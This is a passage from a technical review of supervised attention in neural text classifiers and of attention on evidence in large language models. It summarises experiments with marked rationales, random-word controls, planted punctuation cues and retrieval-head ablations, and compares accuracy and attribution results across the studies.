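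| HANS: items on which simple word-matching rules fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI: items written to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains are small, but across 25 runs those on SNLI and MultiNLI are clearly more than noise. The larger gain on HANS did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Training on shuffled targets lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from constraining the weights. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on SNLI shrank to 0.10.

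Attention's overlap with the marked words rose far more than accuracy did. When a cutoff on the weights was used to pick out the marked words, F1 rose from 49.8 to 69.1 in the hypothesis and from almost 0 to 56.9 in the premise. In ordinary BERT, only 23% of the classification token's attention went to the premise and the separator after it. Supervising all 12 heads raised this to 51%. Since hypotheses in SNLI contain words that give away the label, more use of the premise could explain why the accuracy gain on SNLI-hard was twice that on SNLI.

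Stacey and colleagues also adapted an earlier method that applies the KL loss to the average of all heads. It gained half as much on SNLI but almost the same on MultiNLI (0.87 compared with 0.88, averaged over MultiNLI's two sets). The choice of loss and heads therefore made no visible difference on data from other sources.

### Concentration, word classes or human marking

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether cheaper signals could replace the marking. They used a BiLSTM with one attention layer on e-SNLI, hate-speech posts and restaurant reviews, and compared three additions to the task loss:

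- Regularization penalizes the entropy of the weights, which makes attention more concentrated but does not tell it where to go.
- Semi-supervision uses targets built from nouns, verbs and adjectives. In e-SNLI, such words account for 73% of the marked tokens.
- Supervision uses the human marking.

Supervision and regularization brought attention closer to the marking in all three collections. Semi-supervision had little effect on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Regularization was very sensitive to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.06$, attention on one e-SNLI pair collapsed onto "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, and F1 on the collection dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. Semi-supervision was more stable, and on the restaurant reviews it sometimes matched the marking better than supervision did. However, its targets for the two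 classification tasks weighted each word by how often annotators had marked it, so it still relied partly on human marking.

Supervision barely changed classification scores on the posts and reviews but lowered them on e-SNLI, where BERT had improved. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotation rules, under which people often left words shared by the two sentences unmarked, although a model may need them. The studies' designs may also explain why the results differ. All the information in the BiLSTM classifier passes through the supervised attention, while BERT had nine unsupervised heads in the same layer and 11 other layers. Stacey and colleagues also took targets from the annotators' written explanations, which supplied words from the premise when people had marked only the hypothesis.

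### Four models on 14 tasks

Kamp and colleagues tested whether such gains generalize. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets. The tasks included classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech, natural language inference, and detecting whether a sentence contains an argument or a person's name. For each combination of model and task version, they compared three ordinary training runs with three in which a matching loss supervised the last layer's attention, and estimated confidence intervals by resampling the runs.

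| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Of these, consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 56 combinations improved consistently, and for six combinations the whole interval lay below the ordinary model's score. Intervals from three runs are rough, as Kamp and colleagues warn, but they give no reason to expect a gain by default. The largest relative gain, 22%, was for ModernBERT on hate speech. Without supervision, its F1 on that task was 0.50, compared with 0.66 for BERT, so supervision mostly helped a weak model catch up. On e-SNLI, none of the four models improved.

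These gains were not predicted by the sufficiency of the marked evidence, meaning how closely the probability a model gives from the marked passage alone matches the probability it gives from the full text. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction, with larger gains where the evidence was more sufficient, but it could easily be chance ($r = -0.49$, $p = 0.33$). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent. If a passage is already sufficient for an ordinary model, training on it may add little.

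For individual examples, models tended to be right more often when the sufficiency score was high, meaning that removing the context lowers the probability a lot. This was the opposite of what they expected. The pattern partly follows from how the score is calculated, which here uses the correct label's probability. In a task with two labels, a score above 0.5 requires that probability to be above 0.5 on the full text, so the ordinary model must have been right. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about how useful the marking is for training.

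### Why marked words can be poor targets

Marked words vary in usefulness, both within a passage and between examples. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) showed this in *What to Learn, and How*, using a BERT classifier trained on full texts from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Its accuracy was 68% on full texts and 74% on the marked sentences alone. Dropping about 40% of the marked tokens erased this advantage, while adding an equal number of unmarked tokens did much less harm. Missing a useful word therefore reduces accuracy more than including a useless one, but the squared and absolute losses penalize both errors equally if they are the same size.

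The classifier got 26% of the MultiRC examples wrong when it received only the marked text. It got 27% of those examples right with the full text, so removing the unmarked text caused those errors. Training attention to ignore unmarked text could cause the same kind of error.

Carton and colleagues used these findings to train a model in which one BERT selects tokens and another predicts the label. The marked evidence serves as a training target, as it does in supervised attention, although this method does not supervise attention itself. Counting errors on all tokens equally gave 67.0% on MultiRC, below the ordinary model's 68.1%. Their best variant, which counted errors on marked tokens more heavily, selected whole sentences and let the second BERT see the unselected text, reached 71.2%. The gain over the ordinary model was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where it was not significant.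 These gains come from the best of 72 variants on MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 on e-SNLI, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

Some markings can be shown to be harmful, but skipping the examples whose marked text led to a wrong answer had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left less marked text to train on.

### Targets taken from the model itself

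Another response is to test each marked word on the model and lower its target if the model does not seem to need it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More: Attention Supervision with Counterfactuals for Text Classification*, call their version SANA. It starts from a general word list instead of marked documents. For reviews, this is a public dictionary of sentiment words, and for newsgroup posts, it is the names that a program recognizes. Each word has a mark $A_t$ of 1 if it is on the list and 0 otherwise, and the target is

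$$d_t = \frac{\exp(c A_t)}{\sum_k \exp(c A_k)}$$

With $c = 3$, a listed word has a target 20 times that of any other word. One listed word would have a target of 0.67 in an 11-word sentence but only 0.10 in a 180-word review, so these targets also shrink with length. SANA then repeats three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labels and the current targets.
2. For each listed word in each training text, set its attention weight to zero, rescale the rest and recompute the prediction. If the probabilities shift by less than 0.3, halve the word's mark.
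3. Double $c$ and recompute the targets.

If a word fails the test, its exponent stays the same, because halving its mark cancels the doubling of $c$. The exponent of a word that passes doubles, from 3 to 6 in the first round, so the influential words rise above the rest of the list.

| Data | Labels only | Word list | Word list with SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: sentences from film reviews | 83.96 | 85.12 | 85.72 |
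| IMDB: whole film reviews | 88.07 | 89.30 | 90.10 |
| 20 Newsgroups: hockey or baseball | 86.04 | 87.19 | 89.13 |

The figures are accuracy in percent for a recurrent classifier. BERT without attention supervision did better on all three, with 91.67, 94.10 and 93.25. When Choi and colleagues trained on only 500 film reviews, markings made for each review were more accurate targets than the word list because someone had read the review, but this also made them too expensive to extend to more data.

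SANA's test, like other edits to attention weights, can miss a word's influence if the text repeats the word or the encoder has copied the word's content into other hidden states. Choi and colleagues observed smaller benefits in longer texts and more complex encoders, where both problems should be worse. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses both kinds of target for hate speech detection, training first on human marking and then on targets from its own explanation method.

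### When gains appear

Supervised attention helps most when there are few labeled examples. The gains were clearest with 200 reviews in the study by Bao and colleagues and with a few thousand relations or fewer in the study by Zhong and colleagues, while the gain with half a million sentence pairs was only 0.4 points. With enough labels, attention can learn to focus on much of the same evidence without the marking. Metzner and colleagues added either the highlighted passages or more labeled reports to the training data of their pathology classifier. Both raised the overlap between the highlighted words and the classifier's word-level attention to a similar level, but the highlights improved its phrase-level attention more.

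The method also suits tasks where the main difficulty is finding the few words that decide the label. Zhong and colleagues expect it to help less when the difficulty lies in grammar or in combining several facts, which a weighted average cannot express. Carton and colleagues' results fit this, since their gains were largest on MultiRC, where removing the unmarked text helped an ordinary model most. The trial reports are a partial exception, because attention pretraining barely raised F1 even though finding the right sentence was very difficult.

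The third favorable condition is a change of domain between training and test data. Joshi and colleagues tested two classification tasks on six datasets and found that supervision had little effect on data like the training data but produced large gains on some data from other sources. These gains persisted with few markings, or with a word list in place of markings. They supervised gradient scores and learned explanations as well as attention, so the result is not specific to attention weights. Kamp and colleagues found that supervision raised BERT's F1 for detecting arguments from 0.69 to 0.79 on new topics, but by only about 0.01 on familiar ones. However, the average F1 of the other three models on new topics fell by 3% to 7% with the same sentences and markings.

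## Does supervised attention change what the model relies on?

Supervised attention may help on unfamiliar data because the classifier comes to rely on the marked words, which tend to mean the same thing in every source. But the matching loss measures only the attention weights, so training can reduce it either by making the prediction depend more on the marked words or by changing the weights and little else. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that a classifier can give certain words very little attention and still depend on them.

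To find out which of these happens, researchers have estimated how much each word affects a supervised classifier's predictions, using attribution methods that the training did not target. They have also repeated the training with attention supervised toward random words.

### Attribution methods outside the training

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained 12-layer transformers to label snippets from film reviews as positive or negative. Their training data, SST-2, has 6,920 snippets, and the marking comes from phrase-level sentiment scores. They used the absolute loss to supervise the classification token's attention in the top layer, averaged over the heads. They trained 15 classifiers with this supervision and 15 without it.

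For each attribution method, they computed the evidence token AUC out of 100, so chance is 50. Two of the methods, ALTI and DecompX, follow contributions through the whole network. ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to a layer's attention output, using the values and the skip connection as well as the weights, and then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into parts from individual input tokens and tracks these parts through all the components of every layer. In removal tests on the unsupervised classifiers, removing the words that these two methods ranked highest had the largest effect, so the two methods are better evidence of reliance than the attention weights.

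| Token score | No supervision | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| DecompX with the output layer | 58.5 | 58.4 |

Without supervision, top-layer attention tended to rank the marked words below the others. Supervision reversed this, but four of the other five scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. The fifth, ALTI, rose by 5.5 points, which is too much for chance given 15 runs with supervision and 15 without. But ALTI is calculated partly from the top layer's attention weights, so some of that rise probably comes from the change in the weights themselves.

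Ferreira and colleagues also compared how supervised and unsupervised classifiers ranked the words of the same text. As a baseline, they compared pairs of unsupervised classifiers, which differ only because of their random starting values. For every ranking method except attention, supervised and unsupervised classifiers agreed about as closely as two unsupervised classifiers did.

Yet the supervised classifiers did better on data from other sources. F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 out of 100 on the long film reviews in the Movies collection, by 0.7 on Yelp and IMDB reviews, and by 0.2 on Amazon reviews. On SST-2 itself, it stayed at about 94.3. The gain on Movies has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Much of that gain came from a few unsupervised runs that did badly on Movies, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that supervision mainly makes such runs rarer. But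 Kamp and colleagues found that supervision did not reliably make classifiers with different starting values agree more often on the same texts.

The long reviews took too much computation to analyze with ALTI or DecompX, but the AUC of input times gradient on them was 58.1 both with and without supervision. Supervising rollout instead of attention raised F1 on Movies to 92.7, which is most of the gain from supervising attention, although rollout's own AUC on SST-2 rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. If the gain is real, it does not seem to require the model to rely more on the marked words.

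### How one layer can match the target

Rollout's arithmetic shows how the top layer's weights can change so much while the other scores hardly move. Let $r_t^{(l)}$ be the list of shares that the input tokens have in position $t$ after layer $l$, and let $c$ be the classification token. Then

$$r_c^{(12)} = 0.5\,r_c^{(11)} + 0.5\sum_t \alpha_t\,r_t^{(11)}$$

The supervised weights are the $\alpha_t$. Half of the result comes through the skip connection and doesn't depend on them. In the other half, they multiply states that 11 layers have already mixed. Moving weight from a comma to "superb" changes which mixture enters the final state, but both mixtures may contain much the same information about the review, so the label can still depend on the same words as before.

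The attention scores for each layer fit this account. Supervision raised the AUC only in the top layer, and the lower layers looked the same as those of an unsupervised classifier.

The matching loss can still affect the lower layers, because the top layer computes its weights from their output. But to reduce the loss, the lower layers only have to supply something that distinguishes marked words from unmarked ones, such as a component in the hidden state that the top layer's query can match. The matching loss does not penalize a lower layer for drawing on unmarked words, whereas a loss on rollout does, because rollout multiplies the weights of all 12 layers. Ferreira and colleagues show that the gradient of the rollout loss has an additional term that passes from each layer's rollout to the one below.

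### Forcing the attributions to match

Joint training barely changed rollout, so Ferreira and colleagues checked how far the matching loss could fall. Training on that loss alone brought it to 0.030 for top-layer attention and 0.032 for rollout. Joint training had reached 0.040 for attention but only 0.064 for rollout, twice the minimum. The researchers had chosen the joint training settings based on the task loss, so the matching loss could stay high where the two conflicted.

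They therefore turned the matching loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta)\le b$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the model's parameters, and the bound $b$ is close to the minimum they had just found. This method replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a multiplier that grows while the matching loss is above the bound and shrinks while it is below. From each run, they considered only versions whose matching loss on held-out data was within 10% of the bound, and kept the one with the lowest task loss. None of the jointly trained classifiers had met that bound.

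| Measure | No supervision | Attention constrained | Rollout constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of top-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| AUC of rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| AUC of input times gradient | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| AUC of ALTI | 59.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| AUC of DecompX | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on SST-2 test data | 94.4 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| F1 on Movies | 91.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
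| F1 on Yelp | 94.4 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

Constraining attention made the top layer's attention match the marking almost as well as it could, without lowering F1 on SST-2. But the DecompX and gradient attributions hardly changed, and the gain on Movies disappeared. Constraining rollout shifted the attributions from every method toward the marked words, including those from DecompX, which shares little of rollout's arithmetic. These classifiers very probably relied more on the marked words, but their F1 was lower on every test set.

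Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on marked words does not seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar data. The runs with a higher AUC did not tend to have a higher F1 on the other collections, which fits this conclusion. The drop in F1 is weaker evidence, because the constraint is extreme. It pushes attention to all the unmarked words toward zero in every layer, and the lower layers may need those words to work out what the marked ones mean in context. A milder shift might help, and the researchers say the right amount is an open question. They also tested only one pretrained model on one kind of task.

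### Random words as targets

If the marked words do not explain the gains, other targets might work just as well. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this on models that answer questions about images. It studied two methods that train a model's gradients to match the image regions people consider relevant. In the paper's main dataset, the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that learned to answer from the question alone does badly.

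The two methods raised the model's accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When the targets were random regions, the methods reached 48.1% and 49.1%. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods helped by making the model forget the usual answers. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero worked about as well, reaching 48.9% in its best version.

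Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, applied this control to supervised attention in text classifiers. They trained BERT and DeBERTa to classify sentiment, hate speech and opinions on political topics, and supervised the classification token's attention in the last layer. For the random targets, they chose as many words as people had marked in the same text, using unmarked words where possible. As another control, they used a penalty that spreads attention evenly over the text.

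The table shows BERT's F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked. The columns for marked and random words show averages over five matching losses.

| Training reviews | No supervision | Marked words | Random words | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
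| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With 200 or 500 training reviews, random words helped almost as much as marked ones. The difference of 0.02 is about four reviews in a test set of 189. Marked words were clearly ahead only with 100 reviews. With the full training data, no kind of supervision made much difference. Results on other sources were similar. With the KL loss and 500 training reviews, F1 on Yelp was 0.53 without supervision, 0.80 with marked words and 0.78 with random ones. With all 1,472 reviews, the three scores were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80.

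Part of the gain at 500 reviews may come from instability in the unsupervised baseline. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of training, and the baseline ended up with the highest rate allowed. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three runs. This instability would not explain why random words did so well compared with marked ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also scored words with SHAP, an attribution method that measures how much adding a token to different subsets of the other tokens changes the output on average. In BERT trained on all of SST, the KL loss with marked words raised attention's AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across all their classifiers, the two AUCs were uncorrelated. This agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues found using different attribution methods.

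### The shuffled-label test

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that supervision, like noise, makes it harder for a classifier to memorize its training examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts. Shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn, so the classifier can reduce its training loss only by memorizing each text's label.

Without supervised attention, BERT began to memorize shuffled labels after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With it, neither model converged, and the loss curves were similar whether the supervision used marked or random words. A classifier that has trouble memorizing shuffled labels should also be slower to memorize accidental features of a small training set, which would explain why the gains were large with a few hundred reviews and small with the full data.

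The test supports the claim that supervision slows memorization, but it cannot show that the marked words add nothing. Someone marked "superb" because it supports the label "positive". Shuffling the labels removes that connection, so marked words should do no better than random ones even if they are much more useful with the real labels.

Stacey and colleagues, by contrast, used a much larger training set and found that shuffled targets lowered accuracy, so the noise account does not explain their small gain from the real marking. With that much data, memorization is probably less of a problem, and interfering with it brings less benefit.

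### Planted punctuation cues

Herrewijnen and colleagues got a different result when they planted a false clue in the training data. They took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They turned every full stop and question mark into an exclamation mark in the positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark into a question mark in the negative ones. A classifier could then label the altered reviews from their punctuation alone.

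They tested each classifier on reviews with the same cues, unaltered reviews, and reviews with the cues flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks. A classifier that relies only on the punctuation would misclassify every flipped review.

When three quarters of the training reviews had cues, BERT without supervised attention scored 1.00 on cued reviews but 0.55 on clean ones. The table gives its scores with supervised attention. For the last two columns, a quarter of the training reviews had cues. In that setting, BERT without supervised attention scored 0.07 on flipped cues. The mass loss here penalizes the total weight on unmarked tokens.

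| Matching loss | Clean text, marked words | Clean text, random words | Flipped cues, marked words | Flipped cues, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| KL | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Absolute | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Order | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

With the squared, KL and absolute losses, training attention toward marked words raised F1 on clean text by at least 0.23, while training it toward random words had little effect or lowered F1. The random targets excluded exclamation and question marks, so they also drew attention away from those cues. The benefit must therefore depend on which words attention moved to. Spreading attention evenly gave an F1 of only 0.57.

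The results for the other two losses are weaker evidence that the marked words matter. The order loss helped just as much when random words replaced the marked ones. The mass loss raised the score only to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for random words. When half of the reviews had cues, the order loss lowered BERT's F1 on clean text from 0.83 to 0.75, and the mass loss lowered it to 0.79. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviations published for clean text are identical to those for cued text in every row, so we can't tell how much the clean scores vary. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results for all three losses agree.

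The results on flipped reviews show that BERT still followed the punctuation. When three quarters of the training reviews had cues, its F1 on flipped reviews was 0.00 without supervision and at best 0.01 with it, using marked words and the squared loss. Guessing would score about 0.5. When only a quarter of the reviews had cues, the best version scored 0.27.

A simple example shows how accuracy can improve so much on clean text but not on flipped text. Suppose exclamation marks add 10 to a review's score for "positive", question marks subtract 10, and praise adds only 0.2. On clean text, which has ordinary full stops instead, small accidental effects of other words could easily outweigh the praise. If supervision makes praise add 3, the classifier will get most favorable clean reviews right. But a favorable review with question marks still scores −7, so the classifier labels it negative.

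Stronger supervision made the model rely less on the cues. With cues in half of the reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues increased $\lambda$ and found that F1 on flipped reviews clearly rose when the targets were marked words. They had chosen their usual settings by searching for the best classification score, which gives no reason to prefer a large $\lambda$ unless the reviews used for that search show that the cues are misleading.

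DeBERTa was less vulnerable to the cues even without supervision, with an F1 of 0.88 on clean text when three quarters of the reviews had cues. Three of the losses raised this to 0.93 or 0.94, but supervision with random words also raised it to 0.93. On flipped cues, the absolute loss raised F1 from 0.05 to 0.37 with marked words and to 0.20 with random ones, while the KL and mass losses left it below 0.10. The order loss raised it to 0.45 but lowered F1 on clean text to 0.69. For the squared loss, the published averages for marked and random words are identical in every column, which may be a copying error.

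### Why SHAP showed no change

When three quarters of the training reviews contained cues, supervision with marked words and the squared loss raised BERT's F1 on clean text from 0.55 to 0.83, but SHAP's AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Either SHAP failed to detect a change in what the classifier relied on, or the change was too narrow for SHAP to detect.

The way the researchers scored SHAP makes the first explanation likely. They measured whether marked words ranked above all other tokens, and did not score the planted punctuation separately. The reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. Suppose 25 of the 456 unmarked tokens are planted cues. Even if every cue fell from above all the marked words to below them, the AUC would rise by only 25/456, or about 0.05. The AUC also depends only weakly on how well the classifier works. BERT trained on all the unaltered reviews had an F1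 of about 0.9 or higher, but its SHAP AUC was only about 0.6.

The flipped reviews are evidence for the second explanation, though both explanations can be true. They show that BERT learned to use the words to some extent, but its predictions still followed the punctuation when the two disagreed. Attributions for a cued review should therefore look much the same as before, with the punctuation scoring far higher than everything else.

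The first explanation could also account for the results of Ferreira and colleagues, since the AUC and their rank correlations depend only on the order of the words. If supervision had doubled the contribution of every marked word that already ranked near the top, neither measure would have changed much. But their data contained no planted clue, and their unsupervised classifiers already had an F1 of 94.4, so there was less for supervision to correct. Supervised attention may change reliance noticeably only when the training data contain a strong false clue and the marking directs attention to other words.

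Flipping the cues tests reliance directly because it changes the input, while SHAP and DecompX only estimate reliance. Neither study ran such a test on supervised classifiers trained on ordinary text. To run one, researchers could replace the marked words in a review with neutral ones and measure how far the label's probability falls. A larger fall in classifiers trained on marked words than in those trained on random words would show that supervision had increased reliance on the evidence. An equal fall would suggest that the gains on ordinary text come mostly from slower memorization.

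## Attention on evidence in large language models

A large language model answers a question from a long document one token at a time, and each new token draws on hundreds of attention heads, so there is no single layer of attention to display. Such models also score far higher than the 2019 trial classifiers. If their attention predicted accuracy just as poorly, we could no longer explain that by saying the models barely used the text.

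### A planted fact and its rivals

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well attention mass predicts whether a model can retrieve a fact. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about the river's code and the opening words of the answer. Liu recorded the probability that the model gave to the right number, first with nothing else in the input and then with padding around the fact. The loss is

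$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{padded}}}$$

A loss of 0 means the padding did no harm, and a loss of 2.3 means it made the right answer ten times less likely.

Within each trial, the padded inputs had the same length and the fact stayed in the same place. Some of the padding was neutral text made up of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The rest was competing statements that gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. A few of these statements contradicted the fact by giving the river a different code.

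The softmax gives a reason to expect the two kinds of padding to have different effects. Suppose the fact acts as one token whose attention score is 12 higher than that of every neutral token. Among 32,000 neutral tokens, the fact would still receive 84% of the attention weight. Adding one competing token with the same score as the fact would reduce that to 46%.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, maintained an accuracy of 0.96 or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral padding. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Competing statements caused most of the decline in performance. In inputs of 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 without a competing statement, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. In a separate test, the number of statements about other things explained less than 0.3% of the variation in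 loss.

Liu measured attention mass as the total weight that the last input token gives to the fact's tokens, averaged over the eight heads that gave the fact the most attention when the input contained no padding. The mass fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short inputs to 0.17–0.31 with competing statements. Liu fitted straight lines that predict the loss from either the log of 1/mass or the log of the length. The table covers 126,473 trials with inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

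| Model | Variation explained by mass | Variation explained by length | Average loss, no rival | Average loss, at least one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Mass predicts the loss far better than length does, but much of this advantage probably comes from the difference between inputs with and without a rival. A rival lowers the mass and raises the loss, so any measure that separates the two kinds of input would explain much of the variation in loss. Among inputs without a rival, mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. The models answered 97% to 100% of these inputs correctly, so there was little loss to explain.

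But mass reflects more than whether an input contains a rival. All the inputs with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of competing statements contained at least one rival, yet among them mass still explained 32% of the variation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 2% for length.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass on the fact fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. The model could therefore lose about half of its usual attention to the fact with little effect on the loss. The other models have different thresholds. The fitted lines had slopes from 1.40 to 3.97, whereas a slope of 1 would mean that the probability of the right answer is proportional to the mass. The slope for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.22, so halving the mass goes with a right answer that is 4.7 times less likely.

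Liu did not intervene on attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. A rival might lower the attention mass in the eight heads and also promote its own number through other heads. The lower mass would then accompany the loss without causing it.

### Choosing and averaging heads

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LONGCRAFTER*, trained two base models on 2,000 synthetic examples whose answers quote the supporting passages word for word. They then placed a supporting document at one of five positions among 20 documents. The trained models found it almost every time, while models trained on other synthetic data did worse when it came late, with accuracy as low as 40%. The models trained on quotations also had the highest attention mass at every position, averaged over all heads, layers and response tokens.

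As in a single layer, an average over all heads can hide what happens in the few that attend to the evidence. Training on quotations may also raise the average directly, because a model has to attend to a passage while copying it, and the quoted tokens count in the average. The higher attention mass could therefore reflect more quoting, without the final answer depending more on the evidence. Yuan and colleagues also compared whole models, so their result does not show whether any one model answers correctly more often on questions where its attention mass is higher.

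Raw mass also depends on the attention sink. When nothing in the input is relevant to a head in a language model, most of the head's weight tends to go to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on this sink, 30% on the evidence and 10% on everything else. If the sink's share rises to 80% and the other two shares halve, the mass on the evidence falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although the evidence still gets three quarters of the attention outside the sink. Liu left the sink in the calculation. This is defensible because a head that puts more weight on the sink passes on less of the evidence, but it means that a lower mass does not always indicate a rival.

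In *Expert Heads*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that attend to the supporting documents wherever they appear. They took 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with two supporting documents and eight distractors, and moved the supporting documents through nine positions. A head had to pass two tests at every position. In more than 60% of questions, it had to give both supporting documents more attention per token than any distractor. It also had to rank in the top 10% of such heads for the amount of attention it gave them. In Llama-3-8B, 18 of the 1,024 heads passed, most of them in the middle layers.

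A vote among five of these heads then selected two of the ten documents as the supporting ones. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with a range covering two ways of reading the weights (from the question or from the response).

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, five heads | 88–91 | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Llama-3-8B, written ranking | 66 | 76 | 70 |
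| Mistral-7B, five heads | 88–89 | 71–73 | 80–81 |
| Mistral-7B, written ranking | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| Best separate retrieval model | 75 | 77 | 70 |

Mistral's attention located documents that the model mostly failed to name when asked for a ranking. The researchers limited the written rankings to 30 tokens, which may account for some of the failures. Still, a model's attention can contain information about where the evidence is that its output lacks.

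Wu and colleagues also found that the heads attended to the supporting documents more often and more strongly when the model answered correctly. But easy questions could produce both the clear attention and the right answers. Their ablation experiments varied which heads took part in the vote, but never switched off any heads while the model was answering. The results therefore show that these heads are good at finding documents, but don't show whether the model needs the heads to answer.

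### What a head adds to the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, did switch heads off. They chose the heads with a method called LOCOS, which scores a head by what it adds to the answer's score. For one head and one position $j$ in the input, this contribution is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector at that position, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to score the answer token $y$. This is again the product of weight and content, with the answer token in place of the label.

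Two heads may attend equally strongly to "Paris" when only one of them raises the score of "France", and their attention weights don't show which one does. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, one head has a weight of 0.30 on the right words and contributes about 0, while another has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

A head could also raise the answer's score from everywhere in the text, for example by favoring common words. LOCOS therefore subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text:

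$$S = \sum_{j \in E} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|E|}{N-|E|}\sum_{j \notin E} \phi_j$$

where $E$ is the set of tokens in the planted fact and $N$ is the number of tokens in the input. The final score averages $S$ over the answer tokens in trials that the model got right.

The researchers tested the selected heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to work out the answer from the meaning of a planted fact instead of copying a word. They switched off each head by replacing its query with an average query. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's answers matched the correct ones with 50 heads switched off.

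| Heads switched off | Answer score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Chosen by an earlier method that looks for copying | 0.292 |
| Chosen by the LOCOS formula with attention alone | 0.148 |
| Chosen by LOCOS | 0.000 |

The earlier method selects heads whose most attended token matches the token the model writes next. Switching off random heads left the score between 0.36 and 0.40.

Attention alone accounts for a large part of this effect. In the third row, heads were selected using $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$, which leaves out what the heads write, and switching them off still removed 63% of the score. On Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, selecting heads by attention alone worked about as well as LOCOS. On Gemma-3-27B it worked better: switching off 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. The main advantage of LOCOS is that it worked reliably across all six models.

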